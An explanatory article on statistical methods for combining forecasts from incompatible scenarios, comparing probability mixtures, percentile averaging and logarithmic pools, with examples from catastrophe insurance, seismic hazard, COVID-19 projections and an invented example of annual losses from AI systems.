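# Combining forecasts from mutually incompatible scenarios, and what it does to tail estimates

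## What incompatible scenarios are, and what a combined estimate must deliver

Forecasters who are unsure what will happen often describe several possible futures and make a separate forecast for each. An epidemiologist may project hospital admissions with and without a new virus variant, and an insurer may estimate next year's claims for a normal economy and for a crash. Each of these futures is a scenario, and its forecast holds only if that future comes about. Scenarios are incompatible when at most one of them can come true. But a government deciding how large a reserve fund to keep needs a single figure, such as the average loss to expect or the chance of a ruinous one. Combining the scenarios means turning their forecasts into one probability distribution of losses. This is usually a mixture, which averages the scenarios' probabilities at each level of loss, with each scenario's weight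 equal to the probability that it occurs. The government can use the combined distribution to find both the average loss and the tail, meaning the rare, very large losses.

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear reactor safety analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick add that each scenario is a category (for example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes), and that the categories should exclude one another so that no event is listed twice.

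A scenario can have a weight of 5% or 70% only if its description stands for a class of similar futures. A future described in full detail has almost no chance of occurring exactly as written, just as no hurricane will ever repeat the exact course Hurricane Andrew took in 1992.

### Incompatible futures, joint hazards and disagreeing experts

The right way to combine a list of loss estimates depends on how the estimates arose. They may belong to incompatible scenarios, or to separate hazards, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, that can both strike in one year. They may also come from experts or computer models that disagree about the same quantity. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) mentions an example of such disagreement, in which the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund sets its rates from a weighted average of five hurricane models.

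Joint hazards are the simplest to handle. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics*, a guide from a firm that sells catastrophe models, lists hurricane and earthquake losses to one property portfolio over ten simulated years. Averaging those yearly figures, and ranking them, gives the following (in $ million):

| | Hurricane | Earthquake | Simple sum | Both hazards, added year by year |
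|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | 335.1 | 96.5 | 431.6 | 431.6 |
| Loss reached or passed in 20% of years | 888 | 215 | 1,103 | 888 |

The averages add because averaging the ten yearly totals gives the same result as averaging each column and then adding. This holds even if the hazards tend to strike together. High percentiles do not generally add. The second-largest hurricane loss fell in year 10 and the second-largest earthquake loss in year 5, so no simulated year contains both. Adding percentiles can overstate or understate the combined loss. In another Verisk example, with one coastal zone in Florida and another in Texas and Louisiana, the sum of the two zones' 1% losses is higher than the combined 1% loss (981 million against 902 million), while at the 5% level the sum is slightly lower (124.5 million against 126.0 million).

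The hazards' averages are added without weights because each average already accounts for the chance that the hazard does not strike. Earthquakes caused losses in only two of the ten years, and the mean loss in those two years was 482.5. Multiplying that by the 20% frequency gives the 96.5 in the table. FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss*, which describes part of the US emergency agency's risk index, uses a formula with the same structure, multiplying the value exposed by the yearly frequency of the hazard and by the share of value that past events destroyed. Homer and Li apply this structure event by event. Three possible events with yearly rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and mean losses of 500, 300 and 200 contribute 50, 30 and 100, for an expected annual loss of 180.

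A forecast for an incompatible scenario contains no such discount, because it assumes that the scenario has come true. Suppose the two averages in the table, 335.1 and 96.5, were instead forecasts for the same portfolio if the climate turns stormy and if it stays calm. Their sum, 431.6, would not be the expected loss in either future. The forecaster has to multiply each average by the probability of its scenario before adding. Equal weights give 215.8, and a 10% weight on the stormy climate gives 120.4. The result always lies between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts, whereas the total for joint hazards exceeds each hazard's own figure.

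Good and bad hurricane years tend to even out over a long period, but a lasting difference in climate does not. After thirty years, the portfolio's average loss will be near 335 or near 97, not near the combined figure of 216. That figure fairly summarizes what the insurer knows today, but it poorly describes the losses the insurer will have over any run of years.

A forecaster can always restate hazards that can occur together as incompatible scenarios by listing the combinations. For example, suppose two hazards are independent, one with a 20% yearly probability and a loss of 100, the other with a 10% probability and a loss of 300. There are four cases: neither occurs (72%), only the smaller loss occurs (18%), only the larger occurs (8%), or both do (2%). Weighting the four losses of 0, 100, 300 and 400 by their probabilities gives an expected loss of 50, which is also 20% of 100 plus 10%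 of 300. If the larger loss instead never occurs without the smaller one, the expected loss is still 50, but the probability of losing 400 rises from 2% to 10%. Dependence between hazards therefore doesn't change the expected total loss, but it can greatly change the tail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give a related warning about models of harm from AI systems in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, where they reject methods that simply add up the failure probabilities of individual components.

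Disagreement among experts is harder to classify. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, reviewed methods for combining epidemic predictions and concluded that the choice of method should follow from a hypothesis about why the predictions differ. If each prediction captures a possible future, the combined distribution should keep the spread between them. If each is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the spread resembles sampling error and should be averaged out. Keeping spread that is only noise exaggerates the probability of extreme events and may prompt more drastic action than necessary. Averaging away real differences between possible futures can understate that probability and leave decision makers unprepared.

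One set of predictions can contain both kinds of difference. In a simulated outbreak among 1,000 people, Howerton and colleagues used models that differed in the transmission rate and in whether immunity fades after infection. The transmission rates could plausibly scatter around one true value, but immunity either fades or it doesn't. If it doesn't, each person catches the disease at most once, so the year's cases cannot exceed 1,000. If it does, the disease may become endemic and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases, so a compromise estimate of 1,250 matches neither outcome.

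Scenarios can also represent a decision maker's own options, such as imposing or not imposing a public health measure. A health ministry should compare these scenarios, because averaging them doesn't show which policy to adopt. Weighting is for uncertainties outside the ministry's control, such as the arrival of a new variant.

### Exhaustive sets and the catch-all scenario

Giving scenarios weights that add up to 100% assumes that the set is exhaustive, meaning that one of the scenarios will occur. Some sets are exhaustive by construction, such as immunity fading or not fading, or economic growth below 2%, between 2% and 5%, or above 5%. Sets that analysts assemble from storylines rarely are, because nothing in the method guarantees that the storylines cover every possibility.

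Earthquake researchers have argued over this for two decades. They calculate seismic hazard with logic trees, in which each branch is one possible model of the ground, and they usually require the branches to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. According to *Logic-trees*, a manual page for the widely used hazard program OpenQuake, exclusivity is relatively easy to accept, but exhaustiveness presumes comprehensive knowledge that no one can take for granted in advance. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that either requirement can be met in practice. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, requires only a complete set of known failure scenarios or classes of them, which is attainable but leaves unknown scenarios out of the calculation.

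Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear accidents, said they worried about the accidents its analysts had failed to think of, not those in the study. Kaplan and Garrick answered first that an analysis of any alternative to reactors has the same gap, so the gap is not by itself a reason to choose one over the other. They then proposed adding a catch-all scenario, "other", to the list, which by definition contains everything else. This turns the complaint that the list is incomplete into the question of how much weight the remainder should have.

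Their answer uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Some evidence is always available, because nothing in the catch-all category has happened yet, or it would be on the list. A simple version of the calculation starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After 100 years without an unlisted event, the probability of one in the next year is 1/102, or about 1%. After 10 years, it is 1/12, or about 8%.

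The argument is weaker than it seems. For a new technology the quiet record is short, so the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. The bigger problem is that a quiet record is evidence of how often unlisted events occur, but hardly any evidence of how much damage they do. If the catch-all scenario has a weight of 1%, raising its assumed loss from $100 billion to $1,000 billion adds $9 billion to the expected loss, and no quiet record, however long, will settle which figure is right. The catch-all scenario is still worth including, because omitting it amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which most forecasters would not defend.

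### Four measures of loss

Once the forecaster has a combined distribution, there are several ways to summarise it. Take this small distribution of annual losses:

| Annual loss ($ billion) | Probability | Probability of a greater loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 15% | 5% |
| 40 | 4% | 1% |
| 200 | 1% | 0% |

The expected loss is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses, here 0.6 + 1.5 + 1.6 + 2.0 = $5.7 billion. The exceedance probability of an amount is the probability that the loss is greater than that amount; for $10 billion it is 5%.

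Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that corresponds to a chosen probability. The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 1%, which here is $40 billion. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over a chosen worst share of cases. It is $200 billion for the worst 1% and $72 billion for the worst 5%, since four-fifths of the worst 5% cost $40 billion and one-fifth cost $200 billion.

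Insurers often quote VaR by return period and call a loss with a 1% yearly exceedance probability the 100-year loss. AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, asks companies for their 100-year wind loss and their 250-year earthquake loss. Those figures refer to the largest single event in a year, which can be well below the year's total. In an example from Homer and Li, the worst year has two events, of 500 and 300, so its largest event is 500 and its total is 800. Converting probabilities into return periods also requires the years to be independent, according to the documentation of Aggregate, a software package for loss distributions. Years are not independent if the scenarios are incompatible and whichever one is true stays true from year to year. A 1% exceedance probability may then reflect a 1% chance of a scenario in which such losses come every year, and it would be badly misleading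 to describe them as happening once in a century.

The four measures respond differently to changes in the tail. The next table shows how each changes when the worst loss grows tenfold, and when its probability doubles, with the added probability taken from the zero-loss case (amounts in $ billion).

| Measure | Original | Worst loss is 2,000 | Worst loss has probability 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5.7 | 23.7 | 7.7 |
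| Probability of a loss above 40 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 99% VaR | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| ES, worst 1% | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |

ES is the measure most sensitive to the size of the worst losses. VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the chosen percentile, but it can jump when their probability crosses 1%. An exceedance probability measures how likely losses are to exceed a threshold, but not by how much. The expected loss depends on both size and probability, but it does not show how much of the total comes from rare, large losses. A certain loss of $5.7 billion every year would have the same expected loss as the losses in the table.

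Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because of that last defect: a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook from TU Delft, still lists this definition as one often in use. Kaplan and Garrick want the whole curve of exceedance probabilities, and preferably a family of curves that also shows how unsure the analysts are. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the same in AI risk, and point out that a single curve merges natural variability with gaps in knowledge. A mixture of scenarios is such a curve, so a useful combined estimate includes the expected loss and at least one measure of the tail, and the analysts should keep the separate scenario forecasts next to it.

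### The running example

An invented case allows a comparison of the methods on equal terms. Analysts want the distribution of next year's total losses caused by AI systems, in billions of dollars, and they describe three incompatible scenarios:

| Scenario | Weight | Median loss | Range of the middle two-thirds of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 1 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Middle | 25% | 5 | 1.8 to 13.6 |
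| Severe | 5% | 50 | 18 to 136 |

Within each scenario the loss is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Losses are spread symmetrically around the median in ratio terms, so a loss of more than double the median is exactly as likely as one of less than half. Losses cannot be negative, and their long upper tail pulls the mean above the median. The log standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 1 in all three scenarios. This corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so roughly two-thirds of losses lie between the median divided by 2.7 and the median times 2.7.

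The weights add up to 100%, so the example has no catch-all scenario and assumes that the three descriptions cover every possibility. The weights are invented, and the origin of real ones is disputed. The scenarios exclude one another as descriptions of the world, but their losses overlap. A loss of $10 billion could occur in any of the three, so someone who saw only that figure at the end of the year could not be sure which scenario had come true.

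## Weighting the scenarios by probability, and how this differs from averaging percentiles

A loss can stay at or below some amount x in several ways. Either the mild scenario occurs and the loss is at most x, or the middle scenario occurs and the loss is at most x, or the severe one does. The scenarios exclude one another, so the probabilities of these cases add up. Each equals the scenario's weight multiplied by the probability in that scenario's own forecast. Statisticians call this the law of total probability, and for three scenarios it gives the formula of the mixture:

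F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + w₃F₃(x)

Here F(x) is the probability of a loss of at most x, F₁(x) is the same probability if the first scenario occurs, and w₁ is the weight of that scenario. The formula holds for any number of scenarios and for forecasts of any shape, if the scenarios are incompatible and their weights add up to 100%. Researchers who study expert judgement call the same calculation the linear opinion pool.

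### Averages carry over, percentiles do not

Some measures of the mixture are weighted averages of the scenarios' values. Expected loss is one, as in the example of the stormy and calm climates. An exceedance probability is another, because it is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when the loss exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to the running example, with losses in $ billion. For a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median and the 99th percentile is 10.24 times.

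| | Weight | Expected loss | Chance of a loss above 100 | 99th percentile | ES, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 1.65 | 0.0002% | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Middle | 25% | 8.24 | 0.14% | 51.2 | 76.1 |
| Severe | 5% | 82.4 | 24.4% | 512 | 761 |
| Weighted average of the three | | 7.34 | 1.25% | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| Mixture | | 7.34 | 1.25% | 118 | 233 |

The last two rows agree on the expected loss and the exceedance probability but differ widely on the percentile and the expected shortfall. A percentile is the loss at which F(x) reaches a chosen level, not an average over outcomes, and for a mixture the analyst usually has to find it by trial and error. The chance of a loss larger than 117.7 is 19.6% in the severe scenario and 0.08% in the middle one. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities of 5% and 25%, these add up to 1%, so 117.7 is the mixture's 99th percentile. The weighted average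 of the three scenarios' percentiles is only 45.6, which the mixture exceeds with a probability of 3.0% rather than 1%.

Averaging the scenarios' expected shortfalls (ES) by probability can understate the mixture's ES but never overstate it. The worst 1% of cases from each scenario together make up 1% of the mixture's cases, but not necessarily its worst 1%, so the average loss in the mixture's worst 1% must be at least as large. Averaging percentiles can err in either direction. The weighted average of the medians is 4.45, while the mixture's median is only 1.56, because 70% of the probability belongs to a scenario with a median of 1.

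### Spread within scenarios and between them

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, splits into two parts:

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The symbol Σ means a sum over the scenarios, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of scenario i, and μ is the mean of the mixture. The first part averages the variances within the scenarios. The second measures how far the scenario means lie from the overall mean. In the running example the parts are 616 and 305, for a total variance of 921 and a standard deviation of about 30. If the analysts could learn today which scenario will occur, the variance would fall by 305 on average, or about a third.

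The split between within-scenario and between-scenario variance matters most over several years. Suppose that whichever scenario is true stays true for a decade, and that yearly losses within it are independent. For the ten-year average, the within-scenario variance falls to a tenth, about 62, while the between-scenario variance stays at 305, so the standard deviation is 19. An analyst who wrongly treated each year as a fresh draw from the mixture would divide the total variance of 921 by ten and get a standard deviation of less than 10.

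### Simulating the mixture

Many loss models have no convenient formula, and simulation is then the easiest way to obtain the mixture. For the running example it takes four steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.70 selects the mild scenario, one from 0.70 to 0.95 the middle scenario, and a higher one the severe scenario.
2. Draw a value z from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and multiply the selected scenario's median by e^z. The result is one loss.
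3. Record the loss and repeat, say 100,000 times.
4. Sort the losses. Their mean estimates the expected loss, the 1,000th largest estimates the 99% VaR, the mean of the largest 1,000 estimates the ES, and the share above 100 estimates that exceedance probability.

About 1,255 of the 100,000 losses should exceed 100, give or take 35, so chance alone moves the estimate by roughly 3%. With 1,000 draws, the count would be 12 or 13, give or take 3 or 4, which is too rough for most purposes. Simulating each scenario separately and applying the weights afterwards helps. With 100,000 draws from each scenario, the error in the exceedance probability falls to about 0.6%, and the analysts can try other weights without rerunning the simulation. For losses over several years, they should draw the scenario once and keep it for the whole period, unless they believe the world can switch between scenarios.

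An easy mistake is to draw a loss from all three scenarios in each repetition and record their weighted average. The results have the right mean, 7.3, so checking the mean won't reveal the problem. Their standard deviation is about 6 instead of 30, because every repetition includes a severe loss shrunk to a twentieth of its size, when only about one repetition in twenty should include a severe loss, at full size.

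### Averaging percentiles

A variation on this mistake is a recognised method. If the analyst uses the same z for all three scenarios in each repetition, so that a loss at the 80th percentile of one scenario is combined with losses at the 80th percentile of the others, the results follow the distribution given by percentile averaging. Its formula averages losses at a fixed probability u, where the mixture averages probabilities at a fixed loss:

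Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + w₃Q₃(u)

Q₁(u) is the loss at percentile u in the first scenario. Percentile averaging is also called quantile averaging or Vincent averaging. On a graph with losses along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the mixture is the vertical average of the scenarios' curves, while percentile averaging gives the horizontal average.

In the running example, every scenario's loss at a given percentile is its median times the same factor, so the combined forecast is another lognormal. Its median is 0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.45. (Feeding the average median into a single model would give the same answer here, though averaging inputs does not match percentile averaging in general.)

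| $ billion | Mixture | Percentile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 9.6 |
| Median | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 90th percentile | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| 95th percentile | 26 | 23 |
| 99th percentile | 118 | 46 |
| ES, worst 1% | 233 | 68 |
| Chance of a loss above 100 | 1.25% | 0.09% |

Percentile averaging gives higher losses than the mixture up to about the 94th percentile, and lower ones beyond it. The two methods' estimates of the chance of a loss above $100 billion differ by a factor of more than 13, but a forecaster who compared only the means, or only the 95th percentiles, could easily conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

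The mixture and the percentile average have the same mean because the mean of any distribution is the average of all its percentiles, and the order of averaging over percentiles and scenarios doesn't matter. Their variances differ because squaring gives large values more weight. Percentile averaging blends severe losses with milder ones before squaring, and the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares. For similar reasons, percentile averaging never gives a larger expected amount by which losses exceed a threshold. If a government offered to pay whatever part of next year's AI losses lay above $100 billion, the expected payment would be $1.35 billion under the mixture and about $34 million under percentile averaging, roughly a fortieth as much.

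*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines two normal distributions, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. As weight shifts from the first to the second, the mixture's peak near 1 shrinks and its peak near 3 grows, while the percentile average has a single peak that moves from 1 to 3. At equal weights, the percentile average is centred on 2 and has about 95% of its probability between 1.25 and 2.75, a range that contains only 23% of the mixture's probability.

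Percentile averaging is also easier in practice. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), forecasters often supply only a few percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th. An analyst can average those directly. To build a mixture, the analyst has to estimate the curve between the reported points and also beyond the last one, which is harder and is where the largest losses lie.

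### When percentile averaging is defensible

Suppose three analysts study only the severe scenario. They agree on the spread of losses but estimate the median at 25, 50 and 75. If their estimates differ because of random errors in their data, averaging percentiles is sensible. It gives a median of 50 and keeps the agreed spread, whereas a mixture would add the analysts' errors to the real variability of losses. The severe and mild scenarios describe different possible futures, so averaging across them cancels no error. Howerton and colleagues, who distinguish noisy estimates from possible futures, note that a set of predictions may need one rule within groups and another across them. In the running example, that means averaging the analysts' percentiles within each scenario if their disagreements look like noise, then mixing the three results by scenario weight.

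The best-known evidence for percentile averaging concerns experts forecasting the same quantity. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that simple averages of the two kinds have the same mean, but that the percentile average has the lower variance. They also tested both on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists in the United States. They found that the percentile average did better both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident (too narrow) and when they were underconfident (too wide). The result for overconfident forecasts is more surprising, since narrowing them further should make them worse. They attribute the improvement to the shape of the percentile average.

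Percentile averaging isn't reliably better, though, even for experts who disagree about one quantity. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* re-examined 49 expert-judgement studies and found that percentile averages were on average the most informative of the combinations compared but had degraded statistical accuracy. A test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the percentile average is accurate in 28 of the 49 studies, when two or three rejections would be expected by chance. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes the conflicting advice and suggests choosing a method by experiment for each application. It also proposes a compromise, which averages the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal.

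That advice is of little use for incompatible scenarios. An economist who forecasts inflation every quarter builds up a track record, but at most one scenario in a set will come true, perhaps only once, and the forecasts for the others can never be tested against data. The choice of rule therefore has to depend on what the forecasts mean.

One theoretical result seems to count against mixtures in every case. If several different forecasts are each well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, then their mixture, or linear pool, is too wide to be calibrated. For example, suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent unknowns, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first unknown and another knows the second, so each can give a calibrated forecast with a variance of 1. An equal mixture of their forecasts has an average variance of 1.5, but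 the actual outcomes scatter around the mixture's mean with a variance of only 0.5. The percentile average, with a variance of 1, is closer but still too wide.

The result does not apply to scenario forecasts, because a scenario forecast is calibrated only for cases in which its scenario occurs. Used alone over many comparable cases, the mild forecast would be far too optimistic, since it leaves out the 30% of cases in which something worse happens. By the law of total probability, mixing calibrated scenario forecasts with correct weights gives a calibrated combination. If the weights are wrong, the mixture will be wrong too, but averaging percentiles with the same weights would not correct them.

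### Evidence from a simulated epidemic

Howerton and colleagues tested the two rules on their simulated outbreak, where they knew the truth. Their four models had mean transmission rates of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. In the version of the test most relevant here, immunity faded in two of the models, after a mean of 26 weeks, and did not fade in the other two. They ran each model 100,000 times and combined the four forecasts with equal weights. They then simulated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten possible truths, which covered five transmission rates with and without fading immunity. They compared the two combinations using a standard score for probability forecasts, which rewards a distribution for being both narrow and close to the outcome.

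For total cases over the year, the mixture scored better than the percentile average on 84% of the outcomes. The mixture kept a peak at 1,500 to 2,000 cases, the range for an endemic disease. The percentile average had its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a compromise that matches neither outcome.

For the worst week's cases, the result was reversed and much closer, with the percentile average scoring better on 54% of all outcomes. The worst week comes during the first wave, before immunity has had time to fade, so the models differed mostly in their transmission rates. When the true rate was the mean of the models' rates, so that their differences behaved like noise around one true value, the percentile average scored better on 71% of outcomes.

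The experiment supports the distinction, but its design favored the mixture. Half of the possible truths had fading immunity and half did not, which matched the equal split among the models, so the weights were correct by design. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that all their truths lay within the range the models covered. The score also judges the whole distribution, so the mixture's better score on 84% of outcomes is weak evidence that its 1% tail is accurate.

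A further test added a fifth model with an extreme transmission rate of 2.4. To limit its influence, the researchers trimmed the mixture by discarding the highest and lowest of the five probabilities at each number of cases and averaging the rest. For the worst week, the trimmed mixture beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes. Trimming makes sense if the extreme forecast comes from a mistake, but applied to incompatible scenarios it would badly understate the risk of extreme losses. In the running example, it would leave only the middle of the three scenarios. The chance of a loss above $100 billion would fall from 1.25% to 0.14%, and giving the severe scenario more weight would not raise it.

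### How the US COVID-19 hub combined its projections

The largest practical test of some of these ideas comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has brought together independent research teams since December 2020 to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths months ahead. In each round, between four and nine teams made projections, usually for the same four scenarios. The hub combined the teams' models within each scenario but did not combine the scenarios. According to *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, which reports the hub's projections for the Delta variant, the hub built a separate combined forecast for each scenario, outcome, week and location, weighting the teams equally and trimming the highest and lowest values.

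*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) explains why it stopped there. Scenario projections usually don't specify how likely each scenario is, and the hub ran most rounds mainly to compare policies or explore uncertainty, not to combine scenarios. Of the first 17 rounds, three compared public health decisions and six varied both a decision and an uncertain factor. A weighted average in those nine rounds would have mixed the policies that officials were trying to choose between. The first round included a scenario with no vaccination purely for comparison, although the vaccine already had approval.

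Runge and colleagues accept in principle that scenarios can be pooled into a forecast, provided that the set represents the full uncertainty about the factors that matter most and each scenario has a probability. The weighted combination is then a proper forecast, and the forecaster can revise the weights as evidence comes in. None of the 17 rounds had this design.

Within each scenario, the hub chose between the two rules much as Howerton and colleagues recommend. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) write that the organisers came to see the teams' models as different hypotheses about the world, not as noisy samples from one distribution, and adopted the trimmed mixture as the main method from Round 4. To evaluate it fairly, they used only weeks when a scenario's assumptions were still close to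 reality. The trimmed mixture outperformed both the untrimmed mixture and a version of percentile averaging that takes the models' median at each percentile. Its 95% intervals contained the observed number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median individual model. Mixing calibrated forecasts would have made the intervals too wide, but these forecasts were so overconfident that even the mixture's intervals were too narrow.

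Pooling models within a policy scenario can change what a decision maker learns about that policy. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, individual models typically captured less than half of the spread of the combined forecast. For a county with 200 hospital beds, remaining closed and a two-week intervention led to similar median peaks in hospitalisations, but the combined forecasts gave an 11% chance of running out of beds if the county remained closed and a 34% chance with the two-week intervention.

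The teams reported 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, and the hub assumed that nothing could fall outside that range. That assumption doesn't affect a 95% interval in a single model's forecast, but it would not suit an estimate of rare losses. In the running example, cutting off each scenario in the same way lowers the ES of the worst 1% from 233 to about 220 and makes any loss above $512 billion impossible. The reduction in ES would be larger for a distribution with a heavier tail than the lognormal.

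Combining forecasts week by week may also flatten projected peaks when the models disagree about their timing, as the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub cautioned about its own method in *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022). Suppose two models both project a peak of 1,000 weekly admissions, one in week 5 and the other in week 8, with almost no admissions in the other's peak week. The average projection never rises much above 500, although both models expect hospitals to admit 1,000 patients in a single week. Runge and colleagues recommend calculating the quantity of interest in every simulated run before combining the runs. In this example, that means combining the two peak heights. For losses over a decade, it means combining ten-year totals instead of the separate years.

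Another group, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024), later combined the hub's scenarios in *Ensemble2*. Using ten rounds of projections, they took the median of the four scenarios at each percentile, which is the average of the middle two values. They argue that the hub's scenarios were meant to bracket uncertain factors such as vaccine uptake, so that reality would usually fall between them. They say the method may be unsuitable for scenarios that do not bracket the uncertainty, or may need to average probabilities instead. The combinations were generally well calibrated, and those built from all the models did better than those built from a single model. That comparison mostly shows the value of using many models, and gives little reason to combine scenarios by percentile rather than by probability.

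The bracketing argument matters because many scenario sets do consist of a low and a high value on a continuous scale. If two scenarios have mean losses of 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, the correct variance is 9.3. An equal mixture of the two extremes has a variance of 26, which is too wide, and percentile averaging gives 1, which is far too narrow. Adding intermediate scenarios with their own weights solves this. Five equally weighted scenarios with means of 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 give a mixture variance of 9.

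Taking medians is riskier still when the worst scenario is a distinct possibility, because it discards the highest value at each percentile. Taking medians of probabilities rather than losses makes little difference. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, and in the running example both return the middle scenario, which has a 99th percentile of 51.

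### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasts instead of averaging them. It works with probability densities, which measure how much probability lies near each loss:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × f₃(x)^w₃

The constant c rescales the result so that the total probability is 100%. Because the formula is a product, the combined density is zero wherever any one forecast has a density of zero. Suppose the analysts redefine the mild scenario so that losses above $10 billion cannot occur in it. The logarithmic pool then gives such losses a probability of zero, even though their probability is 95% in the severe scenario. Raising the severe scenario's weight to 99% would not change this.

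A density close to zero has nearly the same effect. In the original running example, the severe scenario's density at a loss of $100 billion is more than 30,000 times the mild scenario's. The logarithmic pool is a lognormal with a median of $1.8 billion. Its mean is $3.0 billion, less than half the correct expected loss. Its 99th percentile is $19 billion, and its probability of a loss above $100 billion is 0.003%, about 1/400 of the mixture's.

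When experts estimate the same quantity, one expert's near-zero density can reflect good evidence, so there may be a case for giving it a veto, as the logarithmic pool does. But according to *Forecast combinations*, Busetti (2017) found that percentile averaging did better than both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. For incompatible scenarios, the veto has no justification. The mild forecast describes losses only if the mild scenario occurs, so its low density at $100 billion is no evidence about losses in the severe one.

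## Why the most severe scenario governs the tail

In the running example, the mild scenario has 70% of the weight but almost no influence on the mixture's chance of a very large loss. To see why, write the mixture's probability of a loss greater than x as the weighted average of the scenarios' own:

S(x) = w₁S₁(x) + w₂S₂(x) + w₃S₃(x)

The probability of a loss above x falls in all three scenarios as x grows, but it falls most slowly in the severe one. A loss above $100 billion is about 180 times as likely in the severe scenario as in the middle one, and a loss above $1,000 billion is about 23,000 times as likely. With ratios that large, the first two terms add little to S(x), so it is close to w₃S₃(x), the severe scenario's weight times its exceedance probability.

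| Loss above ($ billion) | Mixture | Severe scenario's term | Severe scenario's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6% | 4.7% | 41% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 79% |
| 100 | 1.25% | 1.22% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.0068% | 0.0068% | over 99.9% |

By Bayes' theorem, the last column is also the probability that the severe scenario has occurred, given only that the loss exceeded the amount in the first column. The severe scenario accounts for 56% of the expected loss, much more than its 5% weight but much less than its share of the far tail.

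The same approximation also estimates high percentiles. The worst 1% of the mixture's cases come almost entirely from the severe scenario, which has a weight of 5%, so they are roughly the worst fifth of that scenario's cases. The mixture's 99th percentile should therefore be near the severe scenario's 80th percentile, which is 116. The exact value for the mixture is 118. The approximation fails at the 95th percentile because the worst 5% of the mixture's cases include many from the middle scenario.

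The scenario with the highest median does not always have the heaviest tail. Suppose the analysts were much less sure about losses in the mild scenario and raised its log standard deviation from 1 to 2, leaving its median at 1. The severe scenario would still contribute most of the chance of a loss above 100, but the mild one would contribute about 74% of the chance of a loss above 1,000. At large enough losses, a wider spread matters more than a higher median, so analysts should check which scenario contributes most at the loss they care about.

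### Sensitivity to the severe scenario's weight

The next table changes the severe scenario's weight and takes the difference from the mild scenario, or adds it there (amounts in $ billion).

| Severe weight | Expected loss | Chance of a loss above 100 | 99% VaR | ES, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 0.03% | 29 | 47 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.28% | 42 | 100 |
| 5% | 7.3 | 1.25% | 118 | 233 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 2.48% | 181 | 321 |

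Moving one percentage point of weight from the mild scenario to the severe one adds $0.81 billion to the expected loss and 0.24 percentage points to the chance of a loss above 100. Doubling the severe weight from 5% to 10% therefore nearly doubles that chance, while the expected loss rises by just over half. Moving 25 points from the mild scenario to the middle one raises the chance of a loss above 100 only from 1.25% to 1.29%.

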